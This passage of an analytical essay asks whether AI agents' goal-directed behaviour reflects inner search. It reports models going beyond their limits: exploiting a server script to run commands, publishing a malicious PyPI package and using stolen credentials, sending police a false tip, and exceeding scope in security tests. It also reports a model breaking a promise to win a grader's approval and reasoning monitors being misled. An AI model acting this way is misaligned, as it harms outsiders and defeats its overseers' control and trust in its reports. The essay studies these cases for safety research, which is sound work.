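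The experiment doesn't show how the model pursues the aim. A standing instruction, like the one that could explain the model trained to exploit reward model biases, would produce the same numbers without the model comparing any options. Some transcripts do show it comparing options. In one, the late version considers admitting that it can't finish the task, reasons that the unit tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down, and decides to break the promise. But the researchers chose that example because it was striking, and the model makes the comparison in writing, over many forward passes.

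According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found a representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, and steering against it during training changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Unlike the grid-world probes, this shows that the model uses the representation. But as with the rhyme words, a representation can influence behaviour without being part of a search.

The study also doesn't settle what the model's ultimate goal is. The model might seek the grader's approval as an end in itself, or to protect some other objective from further training. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both possibilities without distinguishing them. The second is much closer to the original worry about mesa-optimizers.

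### Agents that work around obstacles

Reports of what agents do on real systems provide less controlled but more vivid evidence. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) described cases in which Claude models exploited a flaw in a server, submitted forms on real websites, accessed restricted data, and got around limits on their own web tools. Anthropic considered the consequences minimal.

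Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several incidents. In one, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. The model found a script on the server that would return any file, including the script's own source code. It found a weakness in that code that let it run commands, which it used to finish the calculation. Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete the task as given.

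This behaviour is clearly goal-directed, but it reveals much less about the mechanism that produced it. Breaking into a server through a faulty script is a standard exercise in computer security, and much has been written about it. Each step could have been a familiar response to what was on the screen, or the model could equally have compared several approaches in its reasoning and picked the most promising.

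Some of the cases did not involve persistent behavior. Claude Haiku 4.5 expected another confirmation page and so submitted a form it should have left unsent. It also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic read the transcript as the model inventing example content, without apparent intent to deceive. A harmful action therefore does not by itself indicate that the model had a harmful aim.

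A month earlier, Anthropic had published a fuller investigation of more serious incidents. Four Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises, after being told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

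This is hard to reconcile with the idea that shallow passes can produce only isolated tricks. The model kept track of how its steps served a goal, and when one step failed, it pursued the same goal another way. In other respects, its behavior fits the post's description well. The second approach was simply the next thing to try, and the investigation found no attempt to conceal evidence and no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise.

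The investigators also ran a test that resembles activation patching on a larger scale. They restarted the model from points in the transcript, edited the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When the investigators made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated reason evidently influenced its behaviour less than its text implied. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another incident, proceeded much less often when the transcript contained signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

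These experiments measure what a model's behavior depends on, which the original transcripts could not, but they can't distinguish search from a strong habit of continuing. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activations, but reports that these only weakly suggested a mismatch between Mythos 5's written output and its internal state. The company withdrew its earlier account of Claude's beliefs because that account had relied on Claude's own reports of them.

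Behaviour can also vary a lot between runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In one of the September cases, an unreleased model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but it usually continued when the investigators restarted it from various points in the transcript. A single fixed objective that controlled all of a model's behaviour would presumably produce more uniform conduct, although chance differences early in a run can also lead a model with the same objective to act differently later.

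Anthropic describes staged scenarios in which models sometimes work against their user's instructions, for instance to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. These scenarios show that models can act on aims the user didn't give them. But the scenarios were designed to elicit this behavior, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

### Persistence, aims and recall

One claim about agents is that they can pursue a goal without inner optimization in any single forward pass. The folder example shows how, and the grid-world model chose its moves in written reasoning before the final pass began. None of the incidents requires optimization within a single pass to explain it. If this claim is right, proving that no forward pass contains search would not show that an agent has no goals.

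The second claim is that recall studies are not evidence about an agent's persistence or its aims. Persistence shows in what a model does when a command fails, and a recall prompt that ends after one token involves no commands. The early and late versions of o3 seemed to differ in their aims, since they responded very differently to the same facts about their grader, yet a causal trace of the Space Needle's location would presumably look much the same in both. The finding that a model recalls facts by lookup is about equally likely whether the model gives up at the first obstacle or works around it for 30 hours, so it should barely change our opinion of the model's persistence.

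It also matters where the aim came from. In the security exercises, the prompt told the model to capture a piece of hidden data, so its pursuit of that data isn't evidence of a mesa-objective. Its readiness to harm outsiders along the way did not come from the prompt, so it must have come from training. The same is true of o3's deference to its grader. These tendencies are closer to what *Risks from Learned Optimization* warned about, whether or not the model uses search to act on them.

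The argument from limited depth still has a practical use. If a model can't plan far ahead within a pass, it has to do its longer planning in text, where people and monitoring programs can read it. Its plans would then be much easier to follow than those of a network like the Sokoban player, which took years to decode. But this depends on the text being a fair record of why the model acts. Anthropic tested monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact, and these monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated persuaded them too.
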